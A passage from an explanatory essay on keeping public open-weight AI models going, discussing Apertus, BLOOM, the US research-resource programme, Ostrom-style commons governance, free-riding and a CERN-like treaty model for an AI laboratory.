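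The universities have no paid service for open weights to undercut, so they lack the commercial motive that probably led Meta to close Muse Spark. But nobody outside can make them train another model, and their funding has an end date. In 2022 an earlier public project, BigScience, brought together more than a thousand researchers to train BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, on a French state supercomputer. BigScience never trained another general model on that scale, and companies' open models soon overtook BLOOM.

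If Apertus were abandoned, it would be more useful to others than most abandoned models, because they could repeat the work. At the speed assumed above, the larger version's main training run would take about five million chip-hours, or $15 million at $3 an hour. An exact repeat would only produce the same model, but a new team could start from a tested recipe, much as PGP's volunteers started from Zimmermann's source code.

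The United States has taken a smaller step. Since 2024 the pilot National AI Research Resource has given researchers computing time, much of it from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. The CREATE AI Act would make the programme permanent. The House Science Committee approved the bill in June 2026, according to the committee Republicans' *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. In September ten House members were still asking their leaders to move it forward, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. Researchers could use the computing time to study or improve open models, but the programme does not promise to produce a general model itself.

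### Sharing more than the weights

Apertus, BLOOM and the American programme are attempts to share something expensive. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) analyses such projects using the ideas of Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for her work on shared resources. She found that communities had managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for long periods, sometimes centuries, without handing them to private owners or the state. Their success depended on rules about who could use the resource and who had to maintain it. Without such rules, a resource is open to all and its users have no duty to maintain it.

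Downloadable weights resemble a resource open to all. Copying them doesn't wear them out, but storing, documenting and curating them takes work, and somebody has to pay for the next model. Garrido-Merchán considers a commons unstable if its members can take without contributing. He divides AI into five layers (data, compute, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) and counts free-riding and scarce compute among the main obstacles to sharing them.

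His framework implies that sharing only the model layer is fragile. Llama's users had the weights, but Meta kept the training data, the computers and the decision about the next version, so users had no say when it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. BLOOM's makers shared far more, including much of the data and a say in how the project ran, but their supercomputer time came from a grant for one project. DeepSeek is a counterexample for now, because it has kept publishing successors while controlling its own data and computers. A company can keep doing this for as long as that suits it.

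Free-riding is a particular problem for public models. Swiss taxpayers paid for Apertus, and a hospital in Texas can use it for free. The hospital's use costs Switzerland almost nothing extra, but free access gives every government a reason to wait for another one to pay. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, deals with a similar problem through a treaty under which member states contribute roughly in proportion to national income. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983, and the laboratory kept running without it.

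An AI laboratory set up on the same basis could survive one government's change of mind, so its promise would be harder to break than a company's promise or a four-year budget commitment. But it would need far more chips than Alps has, and would have to buy them from the same few suppliers. Its member governments would also decide whether to publish each model, and some might want to keep the best ones for themselves.
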